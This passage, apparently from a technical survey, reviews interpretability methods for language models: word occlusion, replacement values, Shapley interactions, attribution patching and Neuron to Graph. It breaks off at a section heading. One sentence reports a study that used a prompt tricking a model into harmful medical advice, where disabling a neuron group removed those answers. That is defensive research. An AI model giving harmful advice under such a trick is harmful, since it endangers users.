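The picture network was most sensitive to nouns, less to adjectives, and less still to verbs. Deleting "baby" from a caption about a baby on a bed changed the best-matching photograph to one of a man lying on a bed. The next-word network was sensitive to most kinds of word, especially those near the end of the sentence. Word identity explained 48% of the variation in scores for the picture network and 38% for the next-word network. Scores also depended on grammatical role. Several of the examined words scored high as the subject of a sentence and low as the second item in a pair, like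 "baby" in "A cow and its baby eating grass".

To describe single units, Kádár and colleagues switched to reading the phrases that most activated each one. They found units that responded to topics such as home electronics, and one that responded to mentions of vehicles followed by verbs of movement, but they did not check these findings by deleting words.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of each word on every other word's vector in BERT. They first masked word i, so that its vector had to come from the context. Then they masked word j as well and measured how far the vector at position i moved:

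f(x_i, x_j) = ‖H(x with i masked)_i − H(x with i and j masked)_i‖

H(…)_i is the vector that BERT computes at position i. The same run, with both words masked, is used to measure each word's effect on the other, so a ten-word sentence needs 10 runs with one word masked and 45 with a pair masked, or 55 in total. In a sentence ending "this will be a little different", masking "different" had a strong effect on the words before it, which could not happen in a left-to-right model.

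To test whether these effects follow grammar, they used the effects to build a tree for each sentence, linking each word to the one it depends on, and compared the trees with linguists' annotations. On short newspaper sentences, 58.6% of the links were correct, compared with 49.5% when every word was linked to the next one and 16.9% for a BERT with random weights. All the methods received the root of each tree in advance.

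When Wu and colleagues used the change in the hidden word's probability instead of the distance between vectors, the share of correct links fell to 52.7%. On a second set of sentences it fell from 41.7% to 34.1%, slightly below the 35.0% from linking neighbouring words. This is good evidence that the internal vectors contain grammatical information that the probability of one word does not capture. They did not test whether BERT needs that information for its predictions, which would have required altering the vectors.

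### When the damage causes the response

All these studies give the network sentences with words hidden, and the network may respond to the gaps themselves. If the unit's activation at "bank" falls from 5.0 to 0.5 when a mask covers "river", the mask itself could cause part of the drop. A unit could also stay active on text that makes no sense, which would make its score misleadingly low.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a network can answer a question confidently even after most of its words are removed. They repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to the network's confidence, as long as its answer stayed the same. One question about the inventor Nikola Tesla was reduced from "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78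 to 0.91. The shortened questions in this reading task averaged 2.3 words. People scored 81 on the full questions and 32 on the shortened ones.

In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was removed first, although the passage describes two teams. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the network rather than the leave-one-out method, and they are right, because a low score for "Broncos" correctly shows that the network wasn't using the word. More worryingly, they found that scores change as the input gets shorter. In another question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

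In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on similarly damaged images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the images, and the original network failed largely because the input was unfamiliar.

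Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a more careful version of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change, but they question what the resulting score means. People expect it to reflect what the model has learned, yet a model's response to a token that never appeared in training depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned" because the explanations communicate something other than what people take from them.

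The same argument applies to units. The mask did cause the drop from 5.0 to 0.5, but another training run might produce an equally good river unit that drops only to 3.0 under the same mask, and the difference would not be evidence about rivers.

Jain and colleagues found this kind of arbitrariness in image networks. They used LIME, which estimates how important each region of an image is by testing many partly hidden copies of it. They repeated the method with eight colours for filling the hidden regions. For a convolutional network, the explanations from different colours agreed with each other barely more than random explanations did.

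### Remedies and their costs

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to train a new network on the damaged inputs, so that the damage is no longer unfamiliar. They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels at several levels of removal on three datasets, training five networks for each combination, for a total of well over a thousand training runs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the method can also favour some explanations for the wrong reason, because of a persistent bias related to how blurry the importance maps are. A more basic problem for studying units is that a network trained from scratch has different units, so testing it cannot show whether the original network's river unit was responding to rivers.

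Including damaged inputs in the original training takes less computation. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with most of its words hidden. Across six datasets, accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement value made almost no difference. Feng and colleagues trained their networks to make uncertain predictions on the shortened questions. Afterwards, they could cut the reading questions only to an average of 5.0 words, and accuracy on full questions did not fall. In their other two tasks, the shortened inputs still averaged under three words. Both methods change the model, so they suit a developer who is building a model to be inspected, but not someone who wants to understand a finished one.

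Replacing a word with plausible alternatives doesn't require changing the model. Harbecke and Alt give the example of a film review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly labelled negative. Deleting "forced" or replacing it with an unknown-word token made little difference, because the rest of the sentence is negative enough. BERT's suggestions for the gap included "old", which left the probability of a negative label at 1, and "warm", which lowered it to 0.0007. Averaging the effects of all the suggestions identified "forced" as important.

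On a sentiment dataset, their scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with those from deletion. On a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical, where deleting a word can itself break the grammar, the correlation was only 0.25. The choice of method clearly affects the scores, but a low correlation doesn't show which method is right. In the film review, the large score may come as much from adding the praise in "warm" as from removing "forced". The replacement method also needs a second model and many runs, with 100 words sampled per gap.

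When Hase and colleagues hid between 20% and 80% of the words in a text, averaging over plausible replacements often gave an accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. They took high accuracy as a sign that the altered text looked natural to the model. This test is doubtful for plausible replacements in particular, because filling most of a review with new words may change its correct label.

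Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the output instead of the input. They adjust the model's answer scores z to Wz + b, fitting W and b so that the adjusted answer on damaged text matches the model's answer on the intact text. With four possible answers, this means fitting only 20 numbers, and the method needs no access to the model's internals. They tested it on image and tabular data and on medical exam questions, where they replaced words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS" in the text given to Llama-3.1-8B. The adjustment reduced the model's drift towards particular answers on damaged inputs. But it is fitted to reproduce the original answer even when the hidden words were the evidence for that answer. It also leaves the unit activations unchanged, so it doesn't help in an input-to-unit experiment.

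### Replacement values in large models

Hase and colleagues found that the mask token and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least in BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. Accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token, and up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. These findings do not transfer well to models that predict the next token. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested Gemma-2b, a small next-token model from Google. They counted an altered film review as unnatural if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges in the table cover three ways of choosing which words to alter.

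| Replacement | Unnatural to the instruction-tuned model | Unnatural to the model fine-tuned on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the words | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Setting attention to zero | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| New words from a Pythia model | 1.3–2.6% | 0.4–1.3% |

The mask token was one of the best choices for BERT but among the worst for the instruction-tuned model. None of the simple methods reliably produced natural text; only newly written words did. However, the Pythia models that wrote these words had been trained to push the text towards a different label, so the words weren't neutral. With the fine-tuned version of Gemma, almost all of the altered text passed as natural. Fine-tuning may have made the model more tolerant of damaged text, or made likelihood a less sensitive test of damage.

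Two recent papers disagree about replacing words with a mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends it for large models, arguing that it removes a word's meaning without introducing unnatural input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a mask means "no information" only to a model that has learned to read it that way. That paper's diffusion language model learns by filling in masked tokens throughout a text, so a mask is a reasonable choice for it. A next-token model gets no such training with masks, zero vectors or padding. The Gemma results support the second paper's view.

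An unfamiliar replacement does not always change the conclusion. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares methods for ranking the words in a prompt by their influence, hiding words first with zero vectors and then with padding tokens. On LLaMA and Qwen models, the proposed methods ranked the same against the alternatives under both replacements. The experiment avoided tokens that mark the start or end of a text because attention heads often put a lot of weight on them. However, Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token. Averages over many passages are also more stable than one word's score for one unit.

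Blocking attention is still common in new work. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses it on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes both images and text, and compares it with five alternatives, including padding tokens, average vectors and blurred images. The paper's reason for blocking attention is that any substitute, even black pixels, is itself a signal.

For a single unit, the most practical safeguard is to hide the word in several ways and trust only effects that appear every time. In the running example, the experimenter could try deleting "river", masking it, and replacing it with "west". The experimenter could also mask "muddy" or "The" instead. If the unit's activation falls as much as it did when "river" was masked, the mask is a more likely cause than the loss of "river".

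Current software makes it easy to try several settings. Interpreto's *Occlusion* tool works with language models from the Hugging Face library and can hide tokens, words or whole sentences. It scores the effect on the model's output, so a researcher studying a unit has to record its activation separately. The Captum library, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used for two of their ranking methods, has a NeuronFeatureAblation function that replaces parts of the input with a chosen value and measures the change in a single neuron.

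## Words that act together, and the cost of testing them

Hiding one word at a time can mislead even with an ideal replacement value, because a word's effect may depend on which other words are present. The table gives the activations of two invented units at "bank" in "The muddy river bank flooded". One activates if either "muddy" or "river" is present, and the other activates only if both are.

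| Visible words | Either-word unit | Both-words unit |
|---|---|---|
| "muddy" and "river" | 4 | 4 |
| "muddy" only | 4 | 0 |
| "river" only | 4 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Hiding either word alone leaves the either-word unit at 4, so both leave-one-out scores are 0, and an experimenter might conclude that the unit ignores both words. Hiding either word alone lowers the both-words unit from 4 to 0, so each word scores 4, and the scores add up to 8, twice the unit's activation. All four scores correctly measure the effect of removing one word from the full sentence, but they don't measure each word's share of the activation.

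### Shapley values and interactions

Shapley values, which come from game theory, do divide the activation into shares. Imagine starting with every word hidden and revealing them one by one in a random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in activation when it appears:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [a(S with i) − a(S)]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over all the sets of words that leave out i, and a(S) is the activation when only the words in S are visible. Two words have only two orders. In the either-word unit, "river" adds 4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 2. In the both-words unit, it adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, again an average of 2. "Muddy" also gets 2 in both units. The shares now add up to 4, but they are the same for both units even though the units behave very differently.

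An interaction term separates them:

I = a(both) − a("muddy" only) − a("river" only) + a(neither)

The interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 for the either-word unit and 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 for the both-words unit. A negative value means the words are redundant, and a positive value means their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a natural example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately gave "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the combination.

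### Finding interactions without testing every subset

A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words and about 10³⁰ subsets, so nobody can test every subset. The usual approach is to hide random subsets, record the results, and fit a simpler function, called a surrogate, that predicts the result from the list of visible words.

The simplest surrogate gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, as LIME does. For the either-word unit, the best such fit is 1 plus 2 for each visible word, and for the both-words unit, it is −1 plus 2 for each visible word. Both fits are off by 1 in every row of the table. Both have an R² of 0.67, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average. Adding a term for the pair raises R² to 1.

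SPEX's surrogate has terms for groups of words:

f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m records which words are visible, k is a group of words, and ⟨m,k⟩ counts the visible words in that group. The either-word unit has coefficients F of 3, −1, −1 and −1 for no words, "muddy", "river" and the pair, in that order, and the both-words unit has 1, −1, −1 and +1. Kang and colleagues derive each word's Shapley value from only the coefficients of groups with an odd number of words. This leaves out the pair's coefficient, which is why the Shapley values were the same for both units.

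SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into bins, most of which contain no more than one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips the sign of the large coefficient in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group. An error-correcting code, of a kind developed for noisy communication channels, then recovers the group from the pattern. SPEX subtracts what it has found and repeats the search.

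The number of runs grows slowly with length. It is 16,128 for 8 to 11 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 inputs. The shortest texts get more runs than they need, since 11 words have only 2,048 subsets. The table gives R² on random masks that SPEX had not used for fitting. SHAP is a standard method for estimating Shapley values.

| Task | Inputs | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
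| Film-review sentiment | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film-review sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on a paragraph (DROP) | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions across articles (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP does badly because Shapley values divide one output and are not designed to predict others. SPEX does outperform LIME, but random masks hide about half of a text on average, so a high R² doesn't guarantee accuracy for small changes to the intact text. The experiments also replaced hidden words with an unknown-word token, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found to be a very unnatural input for an instruction-tuned model.

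In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences people marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that such annotations only list the sentences, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right ones but not that the model combines them in the way SPEX describes.

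Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. They found that when a group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In sentiment and image-captioning tasks, more than 80% of the subgroups with one member fewer also had coefficients among the largest. ProxySPEX therefore fits the results of random masks with boosted decision trees, which build up combinations one word at a time. It then calculates the coefficients from the trees. They tested it on texts of 256 to 512 words and on articles of 64 to 128 sentences. For 256 words, their settings require 4,096 to 16,384 runs. The surrogates were roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than additive ones.

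The shortcut fails when a combination of words has an effect but its parts have none on their own. A unit that is active when exactly one of two words is visible has a large coefficient for the pair and zero for each word alone, so a tree has no good first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations with five-way interactions that had no smaller interactions among the same inputs.

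They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating each head as a "word" that could be switched off. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time, switched off 5,000 random subsets of the heads, and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions. Each group of layers took about two and a half hours on one GPU. Keeping the heads chosen with the resulting surrogates led to more accurate answers on new questions than keeping those chosen with an additive surrogate. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the deeper layers. This unit-to-output experiment suggests that switching off one head at a time would miss some of their combined effects.

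### Counting runs for hidden units

One run of the model gives the activation of every unit, so occluding each word of an n-word text in turn takes n + 1 runs, including one on the intact text, however many units the model has. For a 20-word text, 21 runs of Gemma-2-2B give about 4.8 million leave-one-out scores at a chosen token, one for each pair of a word and one of the model's 239,616 neurons. Interaction searches could share runs in the same way. SPEX fixes its masks in advance, so one set of runs could give the activations of every unit, and only the fitting would have to be done separately for each unit.

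Units can't share runs when each needs its own text. A given sentence may not activate the unit of interest, and the texts that strongly activate one unit usually differ from those that activate another. Occluding 20 words in one well-chosen text per neuron also gives about 4.8 million scores, but takes about 4.8 million runs. Neuron to Graph needs separate runs for each neuron because it starts from that neuron's own top-activating examples.

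Gradients change the arithmetic, but each backward pass covers only one number, such as a single unit's activation or the score of an answer.

| Question | Exact experiment | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How does each of n words affect one unit? | n runs | 1 backward pass |
| How does each of n words affect U units? | n runs | U backward passes |
| How does each of U units affect the answer? | U runs | 1 backward pass |

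Occlusion usually takes less compute than gradients when scanning all units. Gradients save the most compute when measuring how units affect the output, because an exact test needs a separate run for every unit.

### Where the gradient estimate fails

Attribution patching uses this saving to estimate the results of activation patching. If a is a unit's activation, δ the change that patching would make, and M the model's score for an answer, then

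M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

The gradient ∇M is the slope at the starting point, so the estimate assumes the slope stays the same over the whole change. The input-to-unit version makes the same assumption. Suppose a unit's activation is 4/(1 + e^(−z)), and "river" raises z from −4 to 6. Removing the word lowers the activation from 3.99 to 0.07, a drop of 3.92. The slope at z = 6 is only about 0.01, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.1.

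Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope along the path from a baseline input to the real one. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found it much more resistant to such flat regions than a single gradient. However, its scores still don't distinguish redundancy from cooperation. Suppose m and r rise from 0 to 1 as the two words appear, and one invented unit computes 4·min(1, m + r) while the other computes 4·m·r. Integrated gradients gives each word a score of 2 in both units.

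The errors can be large in language models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact effects of connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

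Attention is one source of error, because the softmax that sets a head's weights is nearly flat when one token has almost all the weight. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recompute this step exactly and approximate only the rest. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the whole network after the patched component responds. They add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M. On a task about comparing numbers, this cut the error in Gemma-2-2B from 7.4% to 0.6%. On factual recall in the same model, the error fell only from 52% to 43%, and in one small model the term more than doubled the error until they split the change into several steps.

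Exact tests are therefore still necessary for the components that matter most. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so exact measurements of a few well-chosen components can remove much of it.

### Using attribution to describe groups of units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use gradients to find neurons that contribute to an answer, group them, and describe each group automatically. Their system works in four steps:

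1. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's top five output scores, and keeps neurons whose result exceeds 0.5% of the total of those scores. To avoid some of the problems with flat regions, the backward pass treats nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers.
2. For each remaining neuron it computes two lists. One estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other estimates how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.
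3. It groups neurons that are similar on both lists. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions go into different groups.
4. An explainer model writes descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. A second model predicts the scores from each description, and the system keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real scores.

The input list covers the whole text because, in Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens alone explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

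On eight groups assembled by hand, the system's descriptions of inputs scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and its descriptions of outputs scored higher than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the system because it could write 20 descriptions and keep the one with the best score.

Arora and colleagues then switched groups off. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they switched off the group labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect when switched off alone. As with the either-word unit, these groups may be unimportant, or other groups may do the same job.

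A second experiment, which used a prompt that tricks the model into giving harmful medical advice, shows that a group's label can be inaccurate. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced harmful answers from 28% to zero, but the researchers concluded that the group seems to be involved in following instructions in general.

### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on attribution scores that are both complete and linear. Scores are complete if they add up to the output minus the average output on a baseline. They are linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Shapley values, as SHAP computes them, and integrated gradients have both properties.

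The theorem applies to using such scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given input, for example whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases. For any decision rule, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than guessing.

To see why, suppose a model f has a single input of 1 and a baseline of 0, with f(1) = 4 and f(0) = 0. Completeness requires the score to be 4 whether f is rising or falling at 1. The general proof also works by adjusting the model far from the input to give the score any desired value.

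The guarantee covers the worst case over a large class of models, so it doesn't imply that scores are useless for every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. The researchers did not test language models or hidden units.

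The theorem also assumes that inputs can vary continuously or take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either visible or hidden. The two invented units show a similar failure for such words, since both have Shapley values of 2 and 2 but respond differently to losing one word. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs can avoid it.

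Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to leave-one-out scores because they are not complete. In the two units, the scores added up to 0 and 8, although the activation was 4. Each score measures only the effect of the removal tested. The theorem also does not apply to linear models or to gradients used to predict the effect of very small changes.

If there is a limit L on how fast the output can change as the input changes, we can also run the model repeatedly on the changes of interest. Suppose we want to detect whether the output moves by at least ε when one feature changes by up to δ. Then n runs on random changes never give a false alarm, and they detect such a move with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance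 requires roughly 20,000 runs.

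## Neuron to Graph: occlusion turned into an automatic description

Occluding words in a text shows which ones a neuron depends on there. Describing the neuron in general requires repeating this for many texts and finding what the results have in common, which is too slow to do by hand for a whole model. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automates the process. The program takes a neuron's top-activating examples, uses occlusion to find the words that matter in each, and merges the results into a graph of tokens. The graph also predicts the neuron's activation on new text, so researchers can check how accurate the graph is.

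### One neuron, step by step

One graph in Neuron to Graph describes a neuron in layer 1 that activates on "except" when a word such as "everyone" comes before it. Suppose one of the neuron's top-activating examples is "The meeting ran late, and everyone left except Maria". The sentence and the activations below are invented.

The program first finds the token with the highest activation, which is "except" at 5.0. It then removes the context and restores it one token at a time, working leftwards, until the activation at "except" is at least half its original value. "Except" alone gives 0.3, "left except" gives 0.4, and "everyone left except" gives 4.0. The program stops there and discards the rest of the sentence.

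It then replaces each remaining context word with a padding token and measures the loss:

importance = 1 − a(with the word padded) / a(with the word present)

Both activations are measured at "except". Padding "everyone" lowers the activation from 4.0 to 0.4, so its importance is 1 − 0.4/4.0 = 0.9. Padding "left" lowers the activation only to 3.8, so its importance is 0.05. Importance is the leave-one-out score divided by the original activation.

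*Neuron to Graph* prints this fraction upside down. That would give "everyone" a score of 1 − 4.0/0.4 = −9 and "left" about −0.05, so the word the neuron's activation depends on would rank below one that barely affects it. The paper's written explanation matches the version above, as does the formula in an earlier paper on the method, Foote, Nanda and colleagues' *N2G* (2023). The earlier paper counts a word as important if it scores above 0.75.

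The program then looks for other words that would work in place of "everyone". DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, predicts likely substitutes, and the program keeps those that preserve at least half of the 4.0 activation. For example, it would keep "nobody" if "nobody left except" gave 3.0 and drop "she" if "she left except" gave 0.5. The graph can therefore include context words that none of the examples contained. The program doesn't look for substitutes for "except" itself, so every activating token in the graph comes from an example.

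Finally, the program stores the results in a tree that it reads backwards from the activating token. The branch for "except" leads to a wildcard in place of "left", and from there to "everyone" and "nobody". The end of each path holds the activation as a fraction of the neuron's highest recorded activation. If that maximum is 5.0, the two paths hold 0.8 and 0.6.

Given the new sentence "By then nobody spoke except Ann", the program starts at "except", matches the wildcard to "spoke", finds "nobody", and predicts 0.6. It predicts 0 for a token with no matching path, and if several paths match, it uses the highest value.

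Each wildcard matches exactly one token. "Everyone in the room except" would not match either path, because the gap has three words instead of one. The drawn graph leaves out the wildcards, so it looks more general than the tree that makes the predictions. The graph can also miss a word when either of two words would be enough, because the program stops adding context once it reaches the nearer one.

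### How well the graphs predict activations

Foote and colleagues tested the method on a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons in each layer, or 18,432 in total. For each neuron they took the 20 texts with the highest activations from Neuroscope, a public database. They used ten to build the graph and ten to test it. Each text was 1,024 tokens long. Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on a single Tesla T4 GPU, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

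Neuron to Graph counts a neuron as firing on a token if its activation is above half its recorded maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

Neuron to Graph compares the graphs with two simpler methods built from the same ten texts. A token lookup stores the highest activation seen for each token and predicts that value for the token in any context. A five-token lookup does the same but also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

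| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token lookup F1 | Five-token lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

All figures are averages over neurons. In layer 0, the token lookup has a recall of 0.89 but a precision of only 0.45, because it ignores the context. The five-token lookup has a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.13, because few six-token sequences occur in both sets of texts. The graphs do better overall because they require only the context that occlusion found to matter. Their lead over the token lookup roughly measures what the perturbations add. It is largest in layer 1, at 0.21, and falls to 0.10 in layer 5.

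Neurons in later layers also needed more context. Foote and colleagues shortened the context step by step for 100 neurons in each layer, and the activation fell more gradually in the later layers. A single neuron's activation tended to change in jumps. One neuron in layer 4 responds to "category: reptiles" when the token "idae" appears earlier in the text. "Idae" ends the scientific names of animal families, such as Gekkonidae (geckos). Its distance from "reptiles" varied between texts, but the activation jumped each time the context grew long enough to include "idae". The drawn graph shows this link clearly, but the tree needs a separate path for each distance.

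### Searching a whole model

Once every neuron has a graph, a researcher can search for neurons by token. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appeared both as context and as an activating token. They found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens when they are part of a repeated sequence, such as the second "ab" in "ab … ab". Language models use repetition to predict what comes next, so a neuron like this could be useful.

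The graph lists particular tokens, so it can't express "any repeated sequence". People noticed that pattern. If their interpretation is right, the neuron should also respond to a repeated sequence of new, randomly chosen tokens, for which the graph would predict no activation.

Neuron to Graph also compared every pair of neurons, about 170 million in all, and found 60 pairs whose graphs shared more than 90% of both their context tokens and their activating tokens. A neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 had the same graph. The paper suggests that superposition may spread a feature over several neurons, or that training may have encouraged spare copies. It also proposes using such groups to find all the neurons behind an unwanted behaviour and switch them off together, which would need a further experiment on the neurons' effects.

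Other graphs show neurons that respond to import statements in the programming languages Go and Python. Unrelated behaviours can appear as separate pieces of a graph. For example, one neuron's graph has three pieces, one each for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase.

Garde, Kran and Barez (2023), in *DeepDecipher*, put the graphs on a public website with a search function. A search for "apple" found eight neurons. From the graphs, the researchers judged that five responded to the company and two to the fruit, while one was unclear. A search for "hello" found seven neurons and a search for "hola" found none, which the researchers link to the filtering of the model's training data for English. These counts are only a rough guide, because a neuron that responds moderately to "hola" would not show up if its strongest examples were about something else. The researchers acknowledge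 that a neuron's strongest activations may not represent its general behaviour.

### How much the scores show

The test texts came from the same top 20 as the texts used to build the graphs, so the scores measure how well a graph predicts a neuron on the kind of text that activates it most. They don't test its weaker activations. The butterfly unit in AlexNet showed that a unit's top examples can be unrepresentative of the rest of its behaviour.

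*Neuron to Graph* describes the scores as computed only on tokens where the neuron fired. Precision can't have been computed that way, because every predicted firing would be real and precision would always be 1. The reported values must include false positives on other tokens in the test texts. The earlier paper, which tested 50 neurons per layer, gives separate results for firing and non-firing tokens. The scores for non-firing tokens are almost perfect, but this means little because neurons don't fire on most tokens.

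Precision would probably be lower on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires twice in a 1,000-token test text, and its graph predicts both firings but also gives one false alarm. Precision is then 2/3, about the average for layer 0. If the neuron fires only twice in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, and there is still one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, there will be 100 false alarms and precision will fall to about 2%. The real drop is probably smaller, since false alarms are likely to be more common in texts on the neuron's usual subject, but we can't work out how much smaller from the published test.

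The choice of model also helped. The model's neurons use SoLU, an activation function that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced in *Softmax Linear Units* to make neurons easier to interpret. SoLU discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, and a larger share of neurons then seem to respond to something a person can name. Foote and colleagues chose the model for this reason and expect the method to work less well on ordinary models, where more neurons respond to several unrelated things.

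So the F1 of 0.68 in layer 0 comes from favourable conditions. The fall to 0.37 in layer 5 is more informative, because the conditions there were equally favourable.

### Why exact tokens fail for abstract units

Suppose a unit in a late layer activates on any animal name. Ten texts give at most ten peak tokens, so the graph might contain "heron" and "seal" but not "otter". It would then predict 0 for "otter", which lowers recall. DistilBERT can't add "otter" because it replaces only context words. If "seal" alone was enough to activate the unit in the example, the graph would also predict activation in "seal the envelope", which lowers precision. More examples would help with common animals, but the graph would still have to learn each name separately.

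Descriptions made of exact tokens also miss rules that depend on a word being absent. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such rules in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head and read the rules from the head's weights. Some rules are simple pairs, such as a feature that activates on "then" when "If" came earlier. Another feature activates at "com" in a web address, after "://", but the word "twitter" suppresses the feature by drawing the head's attention away.

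They confirmed this kind of suppression by taking texts that activated a feature and adding one to four copies of a suppressing word at the beginning. On average, each additional copy reduced the activation further. By the paper's most cautious count, more than a quarter of features in the first layer have a suppression rule of this kind.

Neuron to Graph would rarely find a suppressing word such as "twitter", because texts containing it are less likely to be among the feature's top-activating examples. If such a text were included, and padding "twitter" raised the activation from 1.0 to 3.0, the word's importance would be 1 − 3.0/1.0 = −2. The negative score reflects the suppression, but the program treats every word below the threshold as a wildcard.

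Friedman and colleagues also found a feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times. Replacing one occurrence with padding may barely change the activation, so every occurrence could end up as a wildcard.

Their test was stricter than the one for Neuron to Graph in one respect. For each feature, they used the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts on which it did not activate, and kept half of each set for testing. Scores still fell in the higher layers. Most features also needed around 100 rules for a good description, so lists of token patterns can become too long to read.

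### OpenAI's use of the method

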